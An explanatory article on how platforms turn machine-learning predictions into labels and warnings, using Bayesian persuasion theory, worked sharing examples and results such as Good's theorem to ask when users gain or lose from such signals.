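# Can a platform's automated predictions leave its users worse off? The welfare effects of steering choices through information

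## How platforms turn predictions into signals

Online platforms use machine-learning models to predict things their users do not know, such as whether a post is false, whether it will attract an audience or whether a product will suit a buyer. The platform then decides how much of each prediction to reveal and in what form, such as a label, score, warning or recommendation. Because users act on what they see, the platform can steer them by choosing what to tell them, and its interests often differ from theirs. Economists study this steering as *Bayesian persuasion*, and their theory gives a fairly exact way to analyze whether users gain or lose from it.

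### A warning before sharing

TikTok, for example, uses machine-learning models to pick out videos that may contain misinformation. Human moderators then assess them, sometimes with the help of outside fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers cannot settle whether a claim is true, TikTok may put a banner on the video saying that the content is unverified. A viewer who tries to share the video then sees a prompt with the same warning and must choose between "cancel" and "share anyway" (TikTok, 2021). According to TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, the company labelled 9,115 videos in the EU in the second half of 2025, and 31% of the users who saw the prompt did not share.

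That 31% probably overstates the warning's effect, since some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. A comparison with a control group is better evidence. In the original test, shares were 24% lower than in a control group, according to *TikTok*, a case study by Irrational Labs, the firm that designed the prompts.

Facebook and Instagram warn European users in much the same way, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the same six months. Fact-checkers rate a post, and Meta's software finds identical or nearly identical copies and adds the notice to those too. Meta counted over 17 million pieces of content on Facebook with such notices. In Germany, users abandoned 49.5% of their attempts to reshare this content on Facebook and 60.9% on Instagram. Meta is still reviewing whether to keep the practice. In the United States, it has already wound down its fact-checking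 partnership and relies on notes that users write (Indicator, *Meta says community notes is bigger than fact checking*).

*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a test in which an automated system labels posts it classes as AI-generated and gives the reason for the flag. X's head of brand safety said the company is relying more on automated tagging because it is much faster. False positives are the obvious worry, at least for the people whose posts get the label.

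All of these cases follow the same sequence. A model makes a prediction about a post, and the platform turns the prediction into something the user sees. The user revises a belief and acts on it, and the action leaves the user and the platform each better or worse off.

### From prediction to belief

In economics, the *state* is a fact that the user cares about but doesn't know, such as whether their next post will be popular. If half of their past posts were popular, they assign a probability of 0.5 to the next one being popular before the platform gives them any information. This initial probability is called the *prior*.

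A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into predicted states. It makes mistakes, and a table called the *confusion matrix* records how often. For each true state, the table gives the probability of each prediction. Here is the matrix for a popularity classifier that is right 90% of the time, whichever way the post turns out:

| True state | Predicted popular | Predicted unpopular |
|---|---|---|
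| Popular | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unpopular | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Platforms seldom publish such a table. TikTok does report that EU users appealed 62,111 removals under its misinformation policy in the second half of 2025 and that it reversed 45,307 of them, or 72.9%. So errors are common among contested removals. But this figure doesn't give the error rate for labels, because it covers only removals, and people contest the decisions they think are wrong.

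A *signal* is whatever the platform shows the user as a result of a prediction. The *signalling policy* is the rule that sets the probability of each signal for each prediction. A simple policy shows the warning "unlikely to be popular" whenever the classifier predicts an unpopular post, and shows nothing otherwise. A user who sees the warning can use *Bayes' rule* to work out a new probability that the post will be popular, called the *posterior*. It equals the fraction of posts with this warning that turn out popular.

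P(popular | warning) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

When there is no warning, the same calculation gives a posterior of 0.9. A warning appears half the time, so the two posteriors average to the prior of 0.5. Posteriors that average to the prior in this way are called *Bayes-plausible*.

Under Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged post is false depends on the prior share of false posts as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that 30% of posts are false and that a second classifier, also 90% accurate, predicts falsehood. It correctly flags 27% of all posts (0.9 × 0.3) and wrongly flags another 7% (0.1 × 0.7). A flagged post is therefore false with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, even though the classifier is 90% accurate.

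The policy matters just as much. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) states that a signal has no meaning beyond the posterior it induces. If the platform keeps the popularity classifier and the wording of the warning, but also shows the warning on half of the posts that it predicts will be popular, three quarters of all posts get the warning, and about 37% of those turn out popular, up from 10%. If the platform put the warning on every post, the posterior would equal the prior and the user could ignore the warning.

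### The sharing example

Beliefs matter here because they affect what people do. In *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation*, Hossain, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a small example in which a user has drafted a post and must decide whether to share it. A TikTok user deciding whether to pass on somebody else's video faces a similar decision. The post is false with probability 0.3 and, independently, popular with probability 0.5, so there are four possible states. Hossain and colleagues chose a user who cares only about popularity because a platform that wants less misinformation finds such a user harder to persuade than one who cares about the truth.

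| State of the post | Prior | User, if shared | User, if not shared | Platform, if shared | Platform, if not shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unpopular | 0.35 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True, popular | 0.35 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| False, unpopular | 0.15 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| False, popular | 0.15 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The −2 is the user's loss from holding back a post that would have done well. The platform loses most when a false post spreads widely.

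A rational user picks the action with the higher *expected utility*, the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. If the post will be popular with probability p, sharing gives p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and not sharing gives −2p. Sharing is at least as good when 2p − 1 ≥ −2p, or p ≥ 0.25, so this user holds back only when the post has less than a one in four chance of being popular.

With no signal, p is 0.5 and the user shares everything. The user's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, compared with −1 if they never share. The platform gets 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 − 0.15 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, and 30% of what the user shares is false.

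Under the simple policy, a warning lowers p to 0.1, which is below the 0.25 threshold for sharing, so the user doesn't share the post. Under the blurred policy, a warning lowers p only to 0.37, so the user shares it anyway. A signal that never changes what the user does has no value to that user, however much it changes the user's belief.

The platform and the user agree about half of the posts. Both want the user to share posts that are true and popular, and to hold back posts that are false and unpopular. They disagree about the rest, where the platform wants the user to share true posts that few people will read and hold back false posts that would become popular. On these posts, the platform can gain by choosing its signals carefully. It has two classifiers, one for falsehood and one for popularity, each 90% accurate. Their errors are independent given the true state, so both predictions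 are right 81% of the time.

The platform first announces its signalling policy. The user then drafts a post, the classifiers make their predictions, and the platform sends a signal according to the policy. The user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and decides, and both sides receive their payoffs. Hossain and colleagues assume that both sides know the prior, since it is the record of the user's past posts, and that the platform knows what the user wants.

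The announcement at the start represents *commitment*, meaning that the platform fixes its policy in advance and keeps to it. This is a strong assumption. Suppose the platform has promised to warn about every post it expects to be unpopular, and the user relies on that promise. When the user drafts a post that is true but dull, the platform would like to omit the warning, because it gets 1 if the user shares the post and 0 if not. If it did so regularly, the absence of a warning would no longer mean a 90% chance of popularity, and a user who still believed in the old policy would be using the wrong posterior. Economists treat communication without commitment separately, as *cheap talk*. Dughmi and Xu report one defence of the assumption, which is that a sender who deals with the same people over a long period must weigh a short-term gain against the loss of credibility. That is plausible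 for a platform with daily users, though it depends on their being able to notice when the platform departs from its policy.

### Where the model came from

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the general model with a story about a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor is the "sender", like the platform above, and the judge is the "receiver", like the user. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts and the prosecutor wants convictions. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must by law report the result honestly.

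The best investigation for the prosecutor implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and understands how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everybody.

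Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge forerunners, notably Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games and Brocas and Carrillo's 2007 model of a sender who controls the flow of public information. Hossain and colleagues applied the framework to social media and changed what the sender can learn, which matters for anything built on machine learning. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that reveals guilt or innocence for certain, but a platform has only its prediction. With the 90% accurate popularity classifier, no policy can move the user's probability of popularity above 0.9 or below 0.1.

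### Informing users and changing their options

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can change only what the receiver knows, and cannot pay the receiver or alter the receiver's payoffs in any other way. Dughmi and Xu make the same distinction. They place steering people with goods, services or money in a different field, *mechanism design*, and use "persuasion" for influence that depends on knowing something the other party does not.

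The sharing example shows why it helps to distinguish signals from other measures. Suppose the platform sends no signal but adds a confirmation step whose time and annoyance lower the user's utility by 0.1. At p = 0.5 the user still shares, but gets −0.1 instead of 0. A fee of 0.1 would have the same effect, as would a default that keeps every draft private until the user goes through the settings, if doing so also lowers utility by 0.1. If the platform removed the share button, the user would get −1. All of these measures harm the user without providing any information, and the user can't ignore them as they could a useless signal.

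Real warnings tend to mix the two. TikTok's banner gives users information. Its prompt repeats that information and adds a step, which TikTok said was meant to make people pause. TikTok also stops recommending unverified videos in its main feed, which limits how many people they can reach. The 24% drop in shares therefore doesn't measure how much the warning changed beliefs. Some people may have learned something from it, and others may just have been put off by the extra tap.

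### What "worse off" can mean

Whether a platform's predictions can leave users worse off depends on the alternative they are compared with and on when welfare is measured. *User welfare* usually means expected utility before the signal arrives, calculated with the true probabilities. A policy can therefore be good for the user by this measure even if it sometimes leads to a worse outcome. Under the simple warning policy, 5% of the user's posts (0.5 × 0.1) would have been popular but get a warning, so the user holds them back and gets −2 instead of 1. Those posts lower the user's expected utility, but they aren't enough to determine whether the policy is bad for the user.

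One point of comparison is the *no-signal baseline*, which is what the user would get by acting on the prior alone (0 in the sharing example). A standard theorem shows that, under certain premises, no signalling policy can leave a user who reads the signals correctly below this baseline.

*Full disclosure*, where the platform passes on everything its classifiers predict, is a more demanding comparison. The user in the example would then share when the prediction is "popular", for an expected payoff of 0.8, and hold back when it is "unpopular", for −0.2, which averages 0.3. A user who ends up at 0 therefore does as well as under silence, but misses out on 0.3 that the platform could have provided without making its predictions less accurate. The platform has a reason to withhold them, though, because full disclosure lowers its own payoff to 0.21, less than half of the 0.45 it gets by saying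 nothing.

People who complain that social media has made their lives worse are usually making a third comparison, between their lives now and their lives before the platform existed. A user could gain from every signal the platform sends and still have been better off if it had never been built. The sharing example can't measure this because it takes as given the audience, the share button and the wish to be popular, all of which are partly due to the platform. It also leaves out the effects on people who read the false posts, since it counts only the user's payoffs.

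## Why correctly read signals cannot lower a user's expected utility

In the sharing example, the user's expected utility is 0 when the platform stays silent and 0.3 when it passes on its popularity predictions. No policy can lower it below 0 as long as the user reads the signals correctly. This follows from a general theorem, the *no-loss result*.

The theorem concerns a user who must choose from a list of actions without knowing the state. With no signal, the user takes the best action at the prior (the default action), and the resulting expected utility is the no-signal baseline. Now suppose the platform commits to a signalling policy and the user responds to each signal with the best action at the true posterior. Under any such policy, the user's expected utility, averaged over the signals by their probabilities, is at least as high as the baseline. It is strictly higher if the default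 action is no longer best after some signal that the platform sends with positive probability.

In symbols, let μ be the prior, P(s) the probability of signal s and ρₛ the posterior after that signal. Let U(ρ) be the expected utility of the best action at belief ρ. Then, summing over all the signals,

Σ P(s) × U(ρₛ) ≥ U(μ)

### Ignoring the signal

A user can always get the baseline expected utility by ignoring the signals and taking the default action. Someone who reads the signals correctly departs from the default only when, given the signal, another action has higher expected utility. These departures cannot lower the user's expected utility, so it is at least the baseline.

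In the sharing example, the user shares by default and holds a post back only when a warning appears. Sharing a post with a warning would give −0.8 on average, and holding it back gives −0.2. The user therefore gains 0.6 on the half of posts that carry warnings, which accounts for the whole improvement of 0.3 per post on average.

### The shape of expected utility

A second, more geometric proof also shows how large the gain is. The expected utility of any fixed action is linear in the user's belief. In the sharing example, if p is the probability of popularity, the expected payoff is 2p − 1 for sharing and −2p for holding back. Both are straight lines in p, and the user picks the action whose line is higher.

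| Probability of popularity | Share | Hold back | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The values in the last column form a V with its lowest point at 0.25, where the user is indifferent between the two actions. This shape is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph. The maximum of several linear functions is always convex, however many actions and states there are.

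A signal replaces one belief with several possible beliefs that average to it. Under the plain warning policy, the belief of 0.5 becomes 0.1 or 0.9, each half the time. The average of U at these two beliefs is 0.3. On the graph, this is the height at 0.5 of the line joining the two points, where the V-shaped graph of U is at 0.

The picture also shows why the blurred warning policy is worthless to this user. Its posteriors, about 0.37 and 0.9, both lie on the right arm of the V, which is straight. The line between them therefore runs along the arm, so the user ends up at 0.

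### Classifiers that make mistakes

So far the proofs have dealt with beliefs about the post, but a platform can only reveal what its classifier predicts. Hossain and colleagues prove, in a short corollary to their main geometric result, that revealing these predictions doesn't leave users worse off in expectation, even when the classifier makes errors.

Let q be the user's belief that the classifier has predicted "popular". With 90% accuracy and a prior of 0.5, the chance that the post really will be popular is

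p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

This is linear in q. Substituting it into the user's payoffs gives 1.6q − 0.8 for sharing and −0.2 − 1.6q for holding back. Both are still straight lines, so their maximum is convex in q. The platform's signals move q to values that average to its prior value, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. With more states, a matrix replaces 0.9 and 0.1. Its entries come from the confusion matrix and the prior by Bayes' rule, so the user needs to know both.

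Errors reduce the gain. Suppose the classifier is equally accurate on popular and unpopular posts, and the platform warns about every post it predicts will be unpopular. The table compares a user who reads the warnings correctly with one who obeys all of them.

| Accuracy | Reads warnings correctly | Obeys every warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −0.3 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
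| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the classifier is less than 75% accurate, a post with a warning still has more than a one in four chance of being popular. The careful user shares it anyway and loses nothing, while the obedient user would have been better off without warnings. Even a classifier that was always wrong would be as useful as a perfect one to a user who knew this, since they could reverse its predictions.

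### Free evidence

The same inequality has its own history in philosophy, where the question was why anyone should look for more evidence before deciding. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard answer in 1967, when he proved that a person who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule does at least as well in expectation by using free evidence as by ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

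In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz presents Good's proof as a comparison of two averages. Someone who acts without the evidence averages each action's payoff over everything they might have learned, then chooses the action with the highest average. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each possible finding, so their expected payoff is the average of those best payoffs. This second average is never lower than the first, because the best action for each finding has at least as high a payoff as the action chosen without looking.

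Good's theorem measures the gain from free evidence with the person's own probabilities, which may be wrong, so even a badly misinformed user expects the evidence to help. The no-loss result holds by the stricter standard of user welfare measured with the true probabilities, but only because it assumes that the user's beliefs match the true posteriors.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) adds two conditions on the evidence. It must be true, and the possible pieces of evidence must form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one is true in any case. The fact that the platform showed a warning always satisfies both conditions. The statement inside the warning might not, and a user who treats the two as the same can end up worse off.

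### Comparing one policy with another

Hosiasson also proved that a more informative inquiry is worth at least as much as a less informative one. David Blackwell extended the idea in "Comparison of Experiments" (1951). In his ordering, one source of information ranks above another if someone who saw only the first source's output could imitate the second by adding random noise. Economists call the noisy version a *garbling*.

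The blurred warning policy is a garbling of the plain one. A user who receives the plain signals can imitate the blurred ones by tossing a coin whenever there is no warning and pretending to have seen a warning if it lands heads. The plain signals are therefore at least as valuable to every user, whatever that user wants. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the second is a garbling of the first.

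Any policy based on a classifier's predictions is a garbling of full disclosure, and silence is a garbling of any policy. A user's expected utility under such a policy therefore lies between its levels under silence and under full disclosure. For the popularity-minded user in the example, these levels are 0 and 0.3.

Many sources can't be ranked against each other. For example, a flop detector might flag 40% of unpopular posts and no popular ones, while a hit detector flags 40% of popular posts and no unpopular ones. Each classifies 70% of posts correctly. The sharing user gains 0.2 from the flop detector, because it flags a fifth of all posts, all of them certain flops, and holding each one back avoids a loss of 1. The hit detector doesn't help this user, who would share the flagged posts anyway and still shares the unflagged ones because 37.5% of them will be popular. But a more cautious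 user, who shares only when the chance of popularity is at least 75%, would benefit from the hit detector and not from the flop detector. A classifier that is wrong about 30% of popular posts and 30% of unpopular posts is worthless to both users.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a new classifier is better for users, and the same problem arises for the platform. For symmetric confusion matrices, Hossain and colleagues prove that switching to a new classifier never hurts the platform, whatever the payoffs and prior, if and only if every row of the old classifier's matrix is a weighted average of rows of the new one's.

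### True posteriors and believed posteriors

Every signalling policy satisfies Bayes-plausibility, so the condition can't be used to tell a fair policy from a crooked one. The probability of a signal multiplied by the posterior probability of a state after that signal is the probability that the two occur together. Adding this up over all the signals gives the total probability of the state, which is the prior. This holds whatever the platform intends and whether or not it tells the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can observe the state faces no further restriction, since some policy will produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior.

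Suppose the platform announces the plain warning policy but secretly reverses it, warning about the posts it predicts will be popular. The user still believes that a post has a 0.1 chance of popularity with a warning and 0.9 without one, but the true posteriors are now 0.9 and 0.1. Both the beliefs and the true posteriors average to 0.5, because warnings still appear half the time, but the user holds back the likely hits and shares the likely flops. The expected utility is 0.5 × (−1.8) + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −1.3, which is worse than the −1 from never sharing anything.

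Telling the literal truth isn't enough either. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner says "rose or teal". If it is ochre, the owner says "teal or ochre". The owner's statement is therefore always true. The listener can take a bet that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. With no information, the listener should refuse, because the bet loses 1/3 on average.

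A listener who takes the owner's words at face value gives teal a probability of one half after either statement. The bet then seems to be worth 0.5, so this listener always takes it and loses 1/3 on average. A listener who understands how the owner chooses what to say knows that "teal or ochre" always means ochre. This listener bets only after hearing "rose or teal" and gains 1/3 on average. Both hear the same words, so the difference in their results comes from how well they understand the owner's policy. A platform's labels could likewise leave users who misread them worse off, even if every label is true.

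### The five premises

The no-loss result therefore depends mostly on things about the user and the surroundings. It needs all of the following to hold:

1. The user knows the signalling policy, including the classifier's error rates.
2. The user starts from a correct prior and updates it correctly.
3. The user chooses what serves the welfare that is under discussion.
4. The signal adds to the information and options that the user already has.
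5. Nothing else changes in response to the signals.

To read signals correctly, a user needs only the posterior that goes with each signal, not the full policy. Hossain and colleagues prove that someone who cares only about popularity can work out these posteriors from the popularity classifier's error rates and how often each signal follows each popularity prediction, and can ignore the falsehood classifier. A calibrated score is even easier to use, because anyone can treat it as a probability. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user who trusts the score can lose at most twice its calibration error.

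A platform's overall error rate may not apply to a given user, though. If a classifier is right 90% of the time in general but only 60% of the time on posts in the user's dialect, someone who relies on the published figure will follow warnings they should ignore. In the sharing example, that user's expected utility drops from 0 to −0.3.

A signal can leave a user with a wrong prior worse off, even when the policy is public and the user's arithmetic is correct. Suppose 80% of a user's posts would be popular, but the user believes only half would be. With no signal, they share everything and their expected utility is 0.6. When the 90% accurate classifier issues a warning, they calculate a 0.1 probability that the post would be popular and hold it back. The true probability is 0.31, which is high enough to share. Their expected utility falls to 0.54, although their own beliefs gave them good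 reason to expect the warnings to help.

A user can expect to gain from evidence even if their prior is wrong. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a related result in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. When two people have different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior. A platform and a user who disagree about the user's posts could therefore both welcome the same classifier, even though they can't both be right about what it will show.

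Good's argument also assumes that people are certain they will update by Bayes' rule, as Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Someone who suspects they will overreact to a warning can have good reason not to look at it, even if looking takes no money or effort.

The result also assumes that the user's goal matches the user's welfare. In the example, the user wants popular posts, and the payoffs measure popularity. If welfare means something else, such as how the user will feel about the evening afterwards, better predictions of popularity could well lower it by helping the user pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

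The requirement that signals add to what the user already has rules out hidden burdens. If a warning comes with a confirmation step that lowers the user's utility by 0.1 on every post, the plain warning policy still leaves them 0.2 above the baseline, but the blurred policy leaves them at −0.1. The requirement also rules out signals that displace something better, as a label could if it replaced the replies or the source that a reader previously checked.

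Schwarz gives a stranger example of this. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence, and puts a dollar in it. Someone then offers you a note that names one of the boxes, and you think it is 90% likely to be the right one. If you read the note, you will follow it and get 90 cents on average. If you don't read it, you will get the dollar, because your unprompted choice is a better guide to the right box than the note is.

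Finally, reading the signal must not change anything else, including the payoffs. In another of Schwarz's cases, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you can first read a summary that reveals the villain. You would prefer the novel, but after the summary it is no longer much fun and you would settle for the biography, so you are better off not reading the summary. Ignoring it afterwards doesn't help, because you still know who the villain is. Schwarz takes such cases to refute Good's theorem as people usually state it. Once the premises are spelled out, the cases seem instead to show where the theorem doesn't apply.

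Kartik and colleagues find that better outside information can also leave a receiver worse off if the people who supply evidence respond by disclosing less. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) has a similar result about a receiver who investigates before hearing from a sender. The receiver's payoff depends on how the sender reacts to each belief, so it is no longer just a maximum of linear functions and can fail to be convex. With at least three states and three actions, this can happen even in cheap talk where the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state.

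### Hostile design and unlucky outcomes

Both proofs hold even if the platform designs its signals for its own benefit or against the user, because neither depends on the platform's motives. Suppose it sends recommendations instead of labels. A user who reads them correctly follows one only if the recommended action is at least as good, given that recommendation, as the default action. Adding up these comparisons over all the recommendations gives a total that can't be negative. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation purely to get convictions, yet the judge does no worse than by acquitting everyone. While the premises hold, a hostile designer can reduce the user's gain to zero but can't make it negative. To lower the user's expected utility, a platform would have to break one of the premises, for instance by misstating its policy or changing the user's options.

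A particular signal can still lead to a bad result. Pettigrew illustrates this with a choice between staying indoors, which is worth 8, and going out, which is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. The three kinds of weather are equally likely, so going out is worth 7 on average and you stay in. Then you learn, truthfully, that it isn't rainy. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go. If it happens to be windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had without the information. But finding out whether it is rainy still raises your average from 8 to about 9.3, because you go out on two days in three, for an average of 10, and stay in on the third, for 8.

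The same calculation applies to the warnings. On 45% of posts, the warning stops a flop and spares the user a loss of 1. On another 5%, it stops a hit and the user loses 3. The average net gain is therefore 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 per post. Only a record of many posts could show that the warnings were bad for the user on average.

A person who posts every day will soon see results close to the average, but the average is less reassuring to someone making one big decision, such as whether to accept a job. In terms of expected utility, it still makes sense for that person to use a well-understood signal before deciding, though doing so doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

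### People who may refuse free information

All of this assumes that people maximize expected utility. Some philosophers think a rational person may follow a different rule, and in that case refusing free information can make sense.

The economist Maurice Allais described two choices involving a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first, you can have £1 million whatever your ticket, or take a gamble that pays £5 million on tickets 91 to 100, nothing on ticket 90 and £1 million on the rest. In the second, tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing whichever option you choose. On the other eleven tickets, you can have either £1 million on each, or £5 million on tickets 91 to 100 and nothing on ticket 90. Allais thought that many people would choose the certain £1 million in the first case and the chance of £5 million in the second, and that doing so was not irrational.

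Suppose somebody offers to tell you whether your ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, your decision makes no difference. If it isn't, both problems become the same choice between £1 million for certain and a ten in eleven chance of £5 million. Whichever you would then pick conflicts with your current preference in one of the two problems. In that problem you would rather not know, because the information could only lead you to an option you currently reject.

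Lara Buchak developed a risk-weighted theory of choice that allows for preferences like these. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that gathering evidence is sometimes a mistake because the possible gains don't make up for the risk that it will mislead. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can even be commendable as a way of forming beliefs. Someone who finds this implausible could equally treat it as an argument against the risk-avoidance.

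Another group of exceptions involves people with imprecise beliefs, who have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem doesn't extend to such people under several plausible decision rules. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had questioned the theorem on similar grounds in 2008. Under one such rule, Γ-maximin, which Pettigrew discusses, a person finds each action's lowest expected utility across all the probabilities that fit the evidence, then chooses the action for which it is highest.

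This case is more relevant to platforms, because they seldom publish their error rates. Suppose the user in the sharing example can also save the draft for later, for a certain utility of −0.5. Without a signal, the user shares and gets 0. Now the platform adds a popularity warning from a classifier whose accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Whether or not the warning appears, the chance of popularity could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The worst case is −1 for sharing, −2 for holding back and −0.5 for saving the draft, so a user who follows the cautious rule saves every draft and gets −0.5. The user can foresee this and would prefer to have no warnings. If the platform published the classifier's accuracy, this user could calculate a definite posterior, and the warnings would again do no harm.

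## How much of the benefit the platform leaves to the user

The no-loss result means that the platform's signals can't make the user worse off, but a platform that designs them for its own benefit will often leave the user no better off. In the sharing example, the popularity predictions could be worth 0.3 per post to the user. The platform's best policy uses these predictions to change what the user does with about a fifth of their posts, but the user gains nothing.

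### Advice that the user will follow

To find its best policy, the platform only needs to consider policies with at most one signal for each action the user can take. Suppose two different warnings both lead the user to hold a post back. The platform could replace them with one message, "don't share this", and the user would still comply, because an action that is best after each warning is also best when the user can't tell which of them applied. Hossain and colleagues prove that one signal per action is still enough when the platform's classifiers make mistakes.

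Each signal is then a recommendation, and it has to satisfy the *obedience constraint*: the recommended action must be the user's best choice, given that the platform recommended it. In symbols, for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × [w(a, θ) − w(b, θ)] ≥ 0

The sum is over the states θ. P(θ) is the prior, P(a | θ) is the probability that the platform recommends a in state θ, and w is the user's payoff.

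The platform chooses the probability of making each recommendation for each predicted state. Its expected payoff and the obedience constraints are both linear in these probabilities, so this is a *linear program*, which ordinary software can solve. Dughmi and Xu describe the version for a sender who sees the true state. Hossain and colleagues add the confusion matrix, which limits how closely the recommendations can follow the true state.

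### The platform's best policy in the sharing example

The sharing example is small enough to solve by hand. Two classifiers, each 90% accurate, give four predicted states. The table shows how much the platform and the user each gain, on average, if the user holds a post back instead of sharing it.

| Predicted state | Proportion of posts | Platform's gain if held back | User's gain if held back |
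|---|---|---|---|
| True, unpopular | 0.33 | −1.09 | 0.6 |
| True, popular | 0.33 | −2.55 | −2.6 |
| False, unpopular | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| False, popular | 0.17 | 1.65 | −2.6 |

The platform wants the user to hold back every post it predicts is false. The user would be willing to hold back the unpopular ones but not the popular ones, and would ignore advice to hold back only posts with a 90% chance of success.

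However, the user sees only the advice and not the prediction behind it, so the platform can mix the two kinds. Holding back a post predicted false and unpopular gains the user 0.6, and holding back one predicted false and popular costs 2.6. The user will therefore tolerate up to 0.6/2.6, or 3/13, of a popular post for each unpopular one. The platform advises against sharing every post it predicts is false and unpopular, and against about 23% of those it predicts are false and popular. Given this advice, the probability that a post would be popular is

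(0.1 + 3/13 × 0.9) / (1 + 3/13) = 0.25

This is exactly the point at which the user is indifferent.

| Policy | Platform | User | Misinformation among shared posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.45 | 0 | 30% |
| Advise against posts predicted false and unpopular | 0.57 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Platform's best policy | 0.63 | 0 | 17% |
| Full disclosure | 0.21 | 0.30 | 30% |

Hossain and colleagues report a platform payoff of 0.64, but the hand calculation gives 0.635. Full disclosure does not reduce misinformation here because this user cares only about popularity, which is unrelated to truth.

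Out of every 100 posts, the user now holds back about 21. Roughly 16 of these would have flopped and about 5 would have been popular. The user gains 1 unit of utility by holding back each flop and loses 3 by holding back each popular post, so the gains and losses cancel out. The recommendations lead the user to believe that a post has either a 0.25 or about a 0.57 chance of being popular, and both beliefs lie on the same straight arm of the V-shaped graph of expected utility.

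The platform would not gain by also advising against some true but dull posts. Doing so would please the user and so let the platform advise against more false popular ones, but each dull post held back loses the platform 1.09 and lets it hold back only 0.23 of a false popular post, which is worth 0.38.

All this assumes that an indifferent user does what the platform prefers. If the platform doubted this, it could advise against 20% instead of 23% of the posts predicted to be false and popular. That would reduce its payoff by less than 0.01 per post and leave the user with a gain of about 0.01.

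### Judges and car buyers

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is in the same position as the platform. The judge is barely willing to convict the defendants the investigation implicates, and she does no better than if she acquitted everyone. An investigation that revealed the whole truth would let her get every verdict right.

The judge makes errors as often as before, but they fall on different people. If she acquitted everyone, the 30% of defendants who are guilty would go free. Under the prosecutor's investigation, 30% of defendants are innocent but convicted. Her utility is the same in both cases because it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Measuring only user welfare can likewise miss changes in how a platform's advice affects other people.

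Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is general. Except in knife-edge cases, if the sender gains from persuasion and the receiver cannot rule out any state, the receiver is indifferent between two actions. If the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least in every state, they are certain that it is right, so the judge, for example, never acquits a guilty defendant.

The model also applies to a firm that sells a product at a fixed price and decides how much customers can learn from a trial. Without more information, the customer wouldn't buy. In the best trial for the firm, some customers learn that the product is definitely not for them, and the rest end up just willing to buy. Similarly, a car salesman might tell some people to look elsewhere and so gain credibility with the others. The firm takes the entire consumer surplus, even though the customers understand what it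 is doing.

### Better classifiers

If both classifiers were perfect, the platform could advise against every false, unpopular post and a third of the false, popular ones. Its payoff would rise to 0.75, and the user's would stay at 0. The next table shows the same calculation for three levels of accuracy, with both classifiers equally accurate.

| Accuracy | Platform, best policy | User, best policy for platform | User, full disclosure |
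|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

So the platform captures the whole benefit of its better predictions, and the amount that the user misses out on grows.

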